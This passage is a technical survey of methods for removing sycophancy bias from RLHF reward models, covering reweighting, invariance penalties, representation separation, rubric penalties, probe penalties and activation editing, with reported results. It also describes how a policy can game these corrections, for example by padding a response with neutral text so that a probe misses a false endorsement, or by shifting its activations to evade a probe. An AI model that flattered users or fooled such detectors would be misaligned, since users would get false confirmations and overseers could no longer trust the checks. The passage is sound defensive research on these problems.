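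A reward model that ignored the phrase would be about equally accurate on pairs with and without it in every setting. Across all nine settings, the average gap was 3.5 percentage points for the ordinary reward model and 3.0 for DIR. When the phrase appeared in 40% of pairs and usually marked the rejected response, DIR was 6.5 points more accurate on pairs with the phrase, so it was apparently still relying on the phrase. Sampling error may explain some of these gaps. DIR's overall accuracy was on average 3.3 points higher than the ordinary model's, so DIR seems to have improved accuracy more reliably than it removed the reliance on the phrase.

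### Separating the representation

Another approach divides the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the score from only one. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden factors generate each text. Some of these factors depend on a known label, $S$, which marks the unwanted feature, while the others, $Z_C$, are independent of $S$.

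Their first theorem states that $Z_C$ can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, if the distribution of the remaining factors changes enough when $S$ changes. The guarantee holds only if the model fits the data distribution exactly, and a finite dataset can only approximate that distribution.

In practice, the researchers train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Its loss has three parts:

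$$\text{reconstruction error}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z\mid T)\,\|\,p(Z\mid S)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_C,S)$$

Here $T$ is the prompt and response, and $Z$ contains both groups of factors. The second term keeps the compressed values close to a distribution that can change with $S$. The third term uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero when $Z_C$ and $S$ are independent. A small network then learns the reward from $Z_C$ alone.

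The guarantee protects everything independent of $S$, which may not include correctness. If $S$ marks agreement and 80% of users are right, correctness depends on $S$, so the theorem doesn't place it in $Z_C$. A perfect separation could therefore discard some of the information about correctness that the developer wants to keep. Balancing right and wrong users would again help.

A second theorem covers the case where nobody has labelled the unwanted feature, but the dataset records which rater made each judgment. Each rater's reward must be a linear function of some of the hidden factors, and the method recovers the factors that all raters share. These are the legitimate factors only if every rater cares about all of the legitimate factors and no unwanted factor influences every rater.

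Both conditions seem doubtful for sycophancy. If all 40 raters on a project slightly prefer agreement, the method keeps that preference as a shared value. If one of the 40 ignores accuracy, the method can discard accuracy. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that an unwanted factor shared by everyone would look the same as a legitimate one. Their experiments use a known label and so don't test this version.

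Their sycophancy test includes users who suggest right answers and users who suggest wrong ones. In the training data, a response containing "Yes, you are right." was usually a correct response to a user who was right. The researchers then varied how often this happened in the test data. At worst, their method was 63% accurate, compared with 54% for their version of the invariance penalty, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. Their method's accuracy stayed within five percentage points of that of a reward model trained without the phrase, which suggests that even that model often failed to identify the right answer. The reward models all used small, old language models, so the test doesn't show how the method would work on a strong reward model.

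Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate the representation without any bias label. Their method, CausalRM, calculates the reward from one part, $z^c$, and trains a second predictor to guess the raters' choices from the other part, $z^{nc}$. The network learns to make that second predictor fail:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(z^c)-\lambda_{\text{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(z^{nc})+\text{compression and reconstruction terms}$$

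This removes from $z^{nc}$ anything that predicts the raters' choices. If raters reward agreement, agreement predicts their choices, so the objective pushes it into $z^c$, which determines the score. The compression terms may filter out weak or complicated patterns, but the objective has no term that singles out agreement as unwanted.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When the phrase appeared at random in the test data, CausalRM lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy on the original task, while an ordinary reward model lost 11.4. A method that only compresses the representation lost 4.0, so compression probably explains much of CausalRM's advantage. But the phrase doesn't endorse anything the user believes, so the test measures robustness to a stock opening rather than sycophancy.

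### Grading sycophancy as a separate quality

*From Constitutions to Control* makes the reward a sum of separately graded qualities, so that a developer can see and change the weight on each. The researchers used Claude to turn Anthropic's published constitution, a long statement of how its models should behave, into 329 grading criteria. They used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. The reward is

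$$r(x,y)=\sum_i \beta_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $\phi_i$ is a response's grade on criterion $i$ and $\beta_i$ is its weight. They gave the constitution to a language model, asked it to rank several responses to each prompt, and fitted the weights to its rankings.

Gemma 3's rankings produced the unwanted positive weight on sycophancy described earlier. The researchers could change this weight because it was a single number, whereas an ordinary reward model would have spread the preference across billions of parameters.

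A language model rewrites the prompt to remove any sign of what the user wants to hear, then gets a new response to the neutral version. A grader compares the verdict, rating and main concerns in the original response with those in the new one, ignoring how friendly either sounds. If the original shifted towards what the user wanted to hear, it receives a sycophancy grade of 1 to 4, depending on the size of the shift. If it shifted away, it receives a grade for "performative independence", meaning disagreement for show.

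Agreement is acceptable under this system if the model would have given the same judgement without the user's opinion in the prompt. The method needs no answer key, but it detects only changes of judgement. A model that confirms the false claim that lightning never strikes twice, with or without that opinion in the prompt, would receive a sycophancy grade of zero.

To correct the reward, the researchers subtracted a penalty for both kinds of shift:

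$$r'=r-k\,s\,(\phi_{\text{sycophancy}}+\phi_{\text{performative independence}})$$

Here $k$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the original reward. Penalising both directions prevents the model from earning a higher reward by contradicting users. The researchers tried values of $k$ from 0 to 2 and an infinite penalty, which selects the response with the smallest shift and uses the other qualities only to break ties.

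For each training prompt, the researchers used the modified reward to choose among reviews of the same poem or maths solution that were written to justify different ratings from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS on the chosen reviews, then measured how much higher each model rated the same work when the user liked it than when the user disliked it.

The penalty substantially reduced that gap in all three models, including on written arguments, which the training data didn't contain. Stronger penalties brought the gap below those of the existing models used for comparison. The models' scores on a general knowledge test stayed roughly the same.

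Users' opinions still had some effect, even under the strongest penalties. The researchers attribute this partly to grading errors. If the grader wrongly gives a sycophantic review a sycophancy score of zero, the review can still be selected under an infinite penalty. Averaging several grades for each response should reduce occasional errors, but not those the grader makes every time.

The researchers also tried constraining the signs of the weights. Desirable qualities could have only zero or positive weights, and undesirable ones only zero or negative weights. The rankings could then determine how much each quality mattered, but could not make an undesirable quality count in a response's favor. Two criteria for political arguments had no constraint. The results were similar to those without the constraints.

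A sign constraint is weaker than a penalty. If the rankings favour sycophancy, the constraint will usually set the weight on sycophancy to zero, so the reward neither favours nor punishes it directly. Other criteria can still reward it indirectly. For example, if sycophantic reviews tend to receive higher grades for caring about the user, the weight on caring will raise their reward.

In these experiments, the same model wrote most of the candidate responses, graded them and ranked them. It then learned from a fixed set of candidates instead of searching for new high-scoring responses. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which would exploit grading errors more.

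### What an injected phrase can and cannot test

When researchers add a fixed phrase to the training data, they know exactly which examples contain the bias and can control how strongly the phrase predicts the raters' choices. This is a useful way to test whether a method can remove a simple clue that the developer has already identified.

A reward model would pass all the tests that use the phrase "Yes, you are right." if a program deleted that phrase from every response before scoring. The model could still score agreement with a false claim above a correction.

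Most agreement has no fixed wording. A response about the oak can open with three advantages of sitting there and mention lightning only in the last line. It can also leave lightning out, or accept the user's framing and discuss which bench is most comfortable. None of these responses contains a phrase that the reward model could learn to ignore. Some of the same sentences would be appropriate for a user who asked about shade in dry weather, so the reward model has to compare the response with the prompt.

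Labelling this kind of agreement is also much less reliable than searching for a phrase. In the Meta audit described earlier, language models often disagreed about which response was more validating. If a grader picked the wrong response at random in a fifth of mixed pairs, the average score difference between the two labelled groups would shrink to 60% of its true size, and a penalty based on its square would shrink to 36%. A developer could raise $\lambda$ to compensate for random mistakes, but consistent ones are worse. If the grader tends to label warm responses as agreeing, the penalty will train the reward model to score warmth lower.

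A more demanding experiment would label only explicit agreement during training, then evaluate the reward model on agreement expressed through emphasis, omission and framing. The evaluation should use the reversed-stance tests described earlier and include cases where the user is right.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Outside information | Test of sycophancy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
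| Reweighting | Which response agrees and whether the user is right | Invented dataset only | Depends on a small number of mistaken users |
| Copies with the opposite stance | The assumption that the better answer doesn't depend on the stance | Invented dataset only | Keeps raters' factual mistakes |
| Invariance penalty (Wang and colleagues) | A label for agreement; the conditional version also trusts the raters' choices | Prompts where all 50 responses contain the phrase fell from 92.67% to 19.78% | Can penalise warranted agreement when most users are right |
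| DIR (Li and colleagues) | A bias label for each comparison | Accuracy with the phrase rose from 79.7% to 86.2% in the most biased setting | Same as above, and the reward model still used the phrase in some settings |
| Separated factors (Ng and colleagues) | A label for the unwanted feature, or raters with different biases | Worst accuracy rose from 47% to 63% | Can discard correctness if it is correlated with agreement |
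| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | None about agreement | Accuracy loss fell from 11.4 to 1.7 points | Treats anything that predicts raters' choices as legitimate |
| Rubric with a penalty (*From Constitutions to Control*) | Written principles and the model's answer to a neutral prompt | Users' opinions affected ratings much less | Misses false beliefs that the model already holds |

The test results are not comparable because the datasets, models and measures differ. For factual questions with an answer key, crossed data is the simplest choice, and adding an invariance penalty should do little harm. For reviews and advice, which often have no answer key, the rubric method has the most relevant evidence because its test varied the user's opinion instead of adding a phrase.

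Even a successful penalty can create a different problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small model with a reward that penalized length (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). The model's responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so training alone did not cause the change. A penalty on explicit agreement might similarly lead a policy to flatter users by leaving out criticism.

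The researchers prove that testing a reward model on a fixed set of responses can't rule this out, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Two reward models can give identical scores to those responses and different scores to the ones a trained policy later writes. The researchers also found that none of 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted or overcorrected it.

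One recommended test is to optimise at least two different policies against the corrected reward, through best-of-N selection or training, and measure how the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of their responses change. If the reward penalises agreement, the developer should also count how often the resulting policies leave out a necessary warning and how often they contradict users who are right.

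## Correcting a reward model that is already trained

A developer who has no budget for new labels, or who downloaded a reward model without its training data, can still change the model's scores by editing its internal activations, subtracting a penalty from its output, or adding a request for accuracy to its input. These methods are inexpensive, but it is hard to lower the scores of responses that agree with a mistaken user without also lowering the scores of responses that agree with a user who is right.

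### Removing an agreement direction

Before it computes a score, a reward model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so a simple linear classifier (a probe) can read it. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction that separates agreement with the user from disagreement, and removed it in four steps:

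1. Write prompts in which the user suggests an answer, each with one response that gives that answer and one that gives another.
2. Record the final-layer activations at the last token of each response.
3. Subtract the average for disagreeing responses from the average for agreeing ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the agreement direction, $p$.
4. Whenever the reward model scores a response, remove the part of its activations $h$ that lies along $p$:

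$$h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the entire component of the activations $h$ along the direction $p$. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with $h=(3,4)$ and $p=(1,0)$. Removing the component along $p$ leaves $(0,4)$. If the reward model's score is half the first number plus the second, it falls from 5.5 to 4.

Most reward models do end in a weighted sum of this kind, $w\cdot h$. The new score is then

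$$w\cdot h_{\text{null}}=w\cdot h-\alpha\,(w\cdot p)\,(p\cdot h)$$

Removing the direction therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to $p\cdot h$, the probe's measure of agreement. The reward model's weights set the size of the penalty, and the formula has no term for whether the user is right.

Fein and colleagues fitted the direction on separate questions from each of the four sets in their earlier test, which favours the method. The table shows each reward model's cave rate (how often it switches to the user's wrong answer) and help rate (how often it switches to the user's right one), averaged over the four sets.

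| Reward model | Cave rate before | Cave rate after | Help rate before | Help rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

Averaged across all 20 combinations of model and question set, the cave rate fell by about 6 percentage points and the help rate by about 24. The remaining help rates are close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers, so some of that help may be luck.

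The averages conceal large differences between models. On the school maths questions of GSM8K-MC, the cave rate of Skywork-Qwen-0.6B fell from 59.6% to 42.2%, while that of AllenAI-Llama-8B rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The help rate fell for both, from 69.1% to 24.7% and from 96.3% to 27.6% respectively. Both rates should rise or fall with a model's preference for agreement. In AllenAI-Llama-8B they moved in opposite directions, so the edit must have affected something else, perhaps the model's ability to recognise the right answer.

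Suppose AllenAI-Llama-8B is 70% accurate on MMLU when the user suggests nothing, as in the earlier example. Removing the direction would raise its accuracy from 35% to 45% when the user is wrong and lower it from 95% to 81% when the user is right. Overall accuracy would improve only if more than about 59% of users were wrong.

Fein and colleagues conclude that the edit can't reduce faulty agreement without reducing helpful agreement or causing other harm. They also tried to separate the two kinds of agreement with a linear classifier trained on the final-layer activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it scored between 0.49 and 0.77. The highest score came from Skywork-Qwen-8B, which also favored faulty agreement least on average. The same procedure separated long responses from short ones with scores between 0.84 and 1.00.

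The method worked much better on simpler biases. Removing a length direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B raised its accuracy on long correct maths solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on short ones about the same. Removing a hedging direction almost eliminated the five models' penalty for hedged correct answers. Hedging is often present in corrections and absent from false agreement, so a developer might reduce some sycophancy by removing the hedging direction without changing how the model scores agreement. This still needs to be tested on responses to mistaken users.

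The agreement direction could also be partially removed. Fein and colleagues tested only full removal of this direction, but they varied the removal strength $\alpha$ in an experiment on whether reward models favour confident wording more when the answer is right. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength and fell to 0.10 at full strength.

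### Subtracting a probe's score

An older method lets the developer choose the size of the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, replaced the reward $R$ with

$$\hat R=R-\lambda S$$

where $S$ is a probe's sycophancy score, positive for responses it reads as sycophantic and negative for others.

The researchers trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples. A quarter were opinion questions, on which any agreement with the user counted as sycophantic. Training on these alone taught the probe to flag all agreement, so the researchers added 100 examples about whether a film review was positive or negative. In these, agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. The rest were open-ended questions and comments on poems. The probe, which read from a middle layer of the network, classified 94% of the held-out examples correctly.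 Only the film reviews test whether it can distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, so the 94% is a poor measure of that ability.

To set $\lambda$, Papadatos and Freedman sampled 32 comments on each of a set of poems and measured how much $R$ and $S$ varied between comments on the same poem. They chose $\lambda$ so that the typical spread of $\lambda S$ was 0.75 times that of $R$, which meant the penalty had less influence than the original reward. For example, if the rewards had a standard deviation of 2 and the sycophancy scores had one of 4, $\lambda$ would be 0.375.

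They tested the result on 300 poems, using best-of-N with N up to 32. For each poem, the user gave no opinion, said they liked it or said they disliked it, and GPT-4 judged whether stating an opinion had made the model's comment more positive. The positivity gap is how often the comment became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often it did when the user disliked it. One chat model they measured, Starling-LM, became more positive on 70% of poems the user liked and 7% of those the user disliked, a gap of 63 percentage points.

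With UltraRM, an ordinary open reward model, the gap grew as N increased, but with the penalty it shrank. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the gap even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. This may be because Starling-RM was trained only on synthetic preference data, but the researchers also suggest that it may have been too small to learn to reward this kind of sycophancy.

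Another possible explanation is that the probe learned to penalise strong opinions of any kind. In the training examples for poems, the sycophantic comment always shared the user's enthusiasm or dislike, and the other comment was always more neutral. A model that called every poem "interesting" would have a positivity gap near zero but would be no use to a poet. Papadatos and Freedman did not use the penalty in reinforcement learning, and left the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and preserving performance to later work.

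In a more recent experiment, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalised a reward model during training for relying on a sycophancy direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* distinguishes between representing a concept and relying on it. A reward model may need to detect that a response agrees with the user, but it shouldn't prefer the response for that reason. The researchers measure how strongly the model's preference for one response over another depends on the sycophancy direction, and add the square of that quantity to the training loss.

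The method was applied during direct preference optimization to the kind of sycophancy that OLMo 3 acquired from preference data with almost no visible sycophancy. It reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general capabilities. This is better evidence than the poem test that internal directions can guide a correction, but the method changes the policy during training and does not repair a finished reward model.

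### Choosing the size of the penalty

The 0.75 rule would give an unbiased reward model the same relative penalty as a badly biased one. Shapira and colleagues derive a size from the bias itself. They ask which policy stays closest to the ordinary result of training, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, while agreeing with a false stance no more often than the starting policy did. Their Theorem 6 shows that exactly one policy meets this description, and that ordinary training produces it if the developer subtracts the following penalty from the reward of every agreeing response:

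$$\lambda^\star(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m^1_\beta(x)}{m^0_\beta(x)}\right\}$$

As in the section on predicting training, $m^1_\beta$ and $m^0_\beta$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting responses. A penalty of $\lambda$ multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Agreement returns to its starting share when the two averages are equal after the penalty, so $m^1_\beta e^{-\beta\lambda}=m^0_\beta$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the formula. If correcting responses already have the larger average weight, no penalty is needed.

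In the earlier oak example, the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, and agreeing responses always score 0.5 points higher than the others. Then $m^1_\beta/m^0_\beta=e^{0.5\beta}$, so the penalty is 0.5 at every value of $\beta$. The penalty makes all the scores equal, so agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 76% at $\beta=4$.

A developer who wants less false agreement than the starting policy produced needs a larger penalty. In this example, a penalty of about 1.02 would lower the share of false agreement to 5% at $\beta=4$.

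When scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on how strongly the developer optimises. In the earlier example of the shelter under the oak, most responses that agree with the user score below every response that corrects the user. But the vivid plans, which make up 1.5% of the starting policy's responses, score far above those corrections.

| $\beta$ | Agreement without a penalty | Penalty from Theorem 6 | Agreement with the penalty | Vivid plans with the penalty |
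|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27% | 0 | 27% | 4% |
| 1 | 57% | 1.12 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 2.50 | 30% | 30% |

A penalty calculated at $\beta=1$ would be far too small at $\beta=2$. The last column also shows a limit of the guarantee. At $\beta=2$ the policy agrees no more often than before training, but nearly every agreeing response is now the persuasive one. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it lowers the reward of every agreeing response by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities.

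Calculating a penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all false-stance prompts, which prevents a rise only in the average rate of agreement. Suppose the policy starts with 30% agreement on each of two prompts, and the reward for agreeing responses is 0.5 higher than for other responses on the first prompt and 0.5 lower on the second. At $\beta=4$, a shared penalty of 0.21 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 58% on the first prompt and falls to 2% on the second.

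The theorem assumes that the developer knows which stances are false, because the penalty applies only to agreement with those stances. Applying it everywhere would also penalize agreement with users who are right. If a policy agrees with a correct user 90% of the time and agreeing responses score 0.3 higher, ordinary training at $\beta=4$ raises agreement to 97%. With a penalty of 0.5, agreement falls to 80%.

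The developer also needs a way to detect whether each response agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest an LLM judge, a small trained classifier or a linear probe. They point out that responses can express agreement through selective framing, and that a policy could exploit any consistent errors in the detector. They did not train a model with the correction. They cite the poem experiment as support for a shared penalty, but that experiment used a continuous score and the 0.75 rule, so it did not test their formula.

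### Asking the reward model for the truth

The text that a reward model scores normally begins with the user's message. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before it, in which the user asks for accuracy and the assistant promises to provide it. The reward model then scores the response as if the user had asked not to be flattered. The developer doesn't have to change any weights or add the exchange to the policy's prompt.

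For the misconception test, the added request says that the user's beliefs may be wrong. It asks the assistant to judge only the facts, confirming the statement if it is accurate and politely correcting it if not. Because the assistant may confirm or correct, the request doesn't simply invite disagreement.

The researchers repeated the best-of-4,096 test with this prefixed version of the Claude 2 preference model. In the earlier test, about 75% of the ordinary model's choices on the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of an ideal model's. Over all the misconceptions, the prefixed model did somewhat better than the ordinary one, while the ideal model did much better.

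The improvement suggests that the preference model could recognise some falsehoods it had previously rewarded. But a request for honesty can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and the hardest misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most plausible, which may explain much of the remaining gap. With so many candidates, a few false arguments are also likely to be good enough to win even under the stricter request.

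The prefix also helped on more ordinary tasks, where choosing among up to 32 responses with the prefixed preference model consistently gave less sycophantic results than choosing with the ordinary one. But the researchers wrote a different request for each task. The one for comments on a text told the assistant to ignore the user's opinions, which would be a poor instruction when a user wants help choosing a sofa. A developer with mixed traffic would need either a more general request or a way to choose the right one for each prompt.

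Every user in the misconception test is wrong, so the test can't show whether the prefix makes the preference model less likely to favor responses that agree with users who are right. A developer can check this in an afternoon by scoring existing pairs with and without the prefix.

### Checks before using the corrected scores

| What to check | How to check it | Reason to reject the correction |
|---|---|---|
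| Accuracy when the user is right | Score the same answers with and without a correct suggestion | The suggestion makes the reward model less accurate |
| Accuracy when the user is wrong | Score the same answers with and without a wrong suggestion | The suggestion still makes the reward model much less accurate |
| General quality | Use a broad benchmark and tasks with an answer key | The loss is as large as the difference between competing reward models |
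| The resulting policy | Optimise against the old and new scores | Sycophancy falls, but correctness also falls or another bad habit grows |
| The agreement detector | Compare it with people or a grader that had no part in training | The detector reports less agreement than they do |

A model can score low on sycophancy and still answer many questions wrong, so a low sycophancy score is not enough on its own. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to give the same answer to every question. Its sycophancy score improved by 0.24 under one of the two test prompts, because a model that always gives one answer never changes it to please a user. Its accuracy fell to about 50%.

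Corrections also need to meet a strict standard on general benchmarks. Fein and colleagues accepted a correction if they could rule out a loss of more than 5 percentage points on RewardBench 2. They chose that margin to match the spread among the leading reward models, so a correction could pass and still erase most of the advantage of choosing the best one. The average losses were under one point, but they ran these checks only on the corrections for length, position, hedging and confidence, not on the one for agreement.

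Corrections can also change the scale of the scores without changing their order. For one of the Skywork reward models, removing the hedging direction shrank the average lead of preferred responses over rejected ones from 20.2 points to 5.2, with almost no change in accuracy. At the same $\beta$, training against the new scores would be about a quarter as strong. The policy might then move less, and sycophancy might rise less for that reason alone. Lamparth and colleagues note this sensitivity to scale and describe a version of the correction that adjusts for it. A developer can also compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model.

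A correction can also reduce a bias measured across all prompts together without reducing it within each prompt. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier method for removing length bias, which cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure was misleading for that use. The same could happen with agreement if the correction mostly lowers scores on prompts where every response agrees with the user.

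A policy that exploits the detector will produce agreeing responses that the detector misses. The probe used by Papadatos and Freedman averages activations over all the tokens in an open-ended response, so padding might fool it. Suppose 50 tokens endorse the oak as a shelter and have an average sycophancy score of +4. Adding 150 tokens of neutral gardening advice with an average of −2 would bring the whole response to −0.5 without removing the endorsement. Possible signs of exploitation to check for include growing length, vague opening caveats and advice that accepts a false premise without saying so.

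The developer should therefore read the responses with the lowest detector scores and the highest rewards, and have people judge a random sample without seeing either number. The developer should repeat both checks as training continues, because reinforcement learning searches far more widely for such loopholes than best-of-N with N = 32 does.

Fel and colleagues found that a probe reading the model under training can stop working if the training signal passes through the probe's score, because the model can change its activations instead of its behaviour. The original probe stayed largely reliable when they blocked that path, and a new linear probe fitted after training could recover the concept in most cases. A probe inside a fixed reward model avoids this problem because training the policy can't alter the reward model's activations for a given text, though the policy can still change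 the text.
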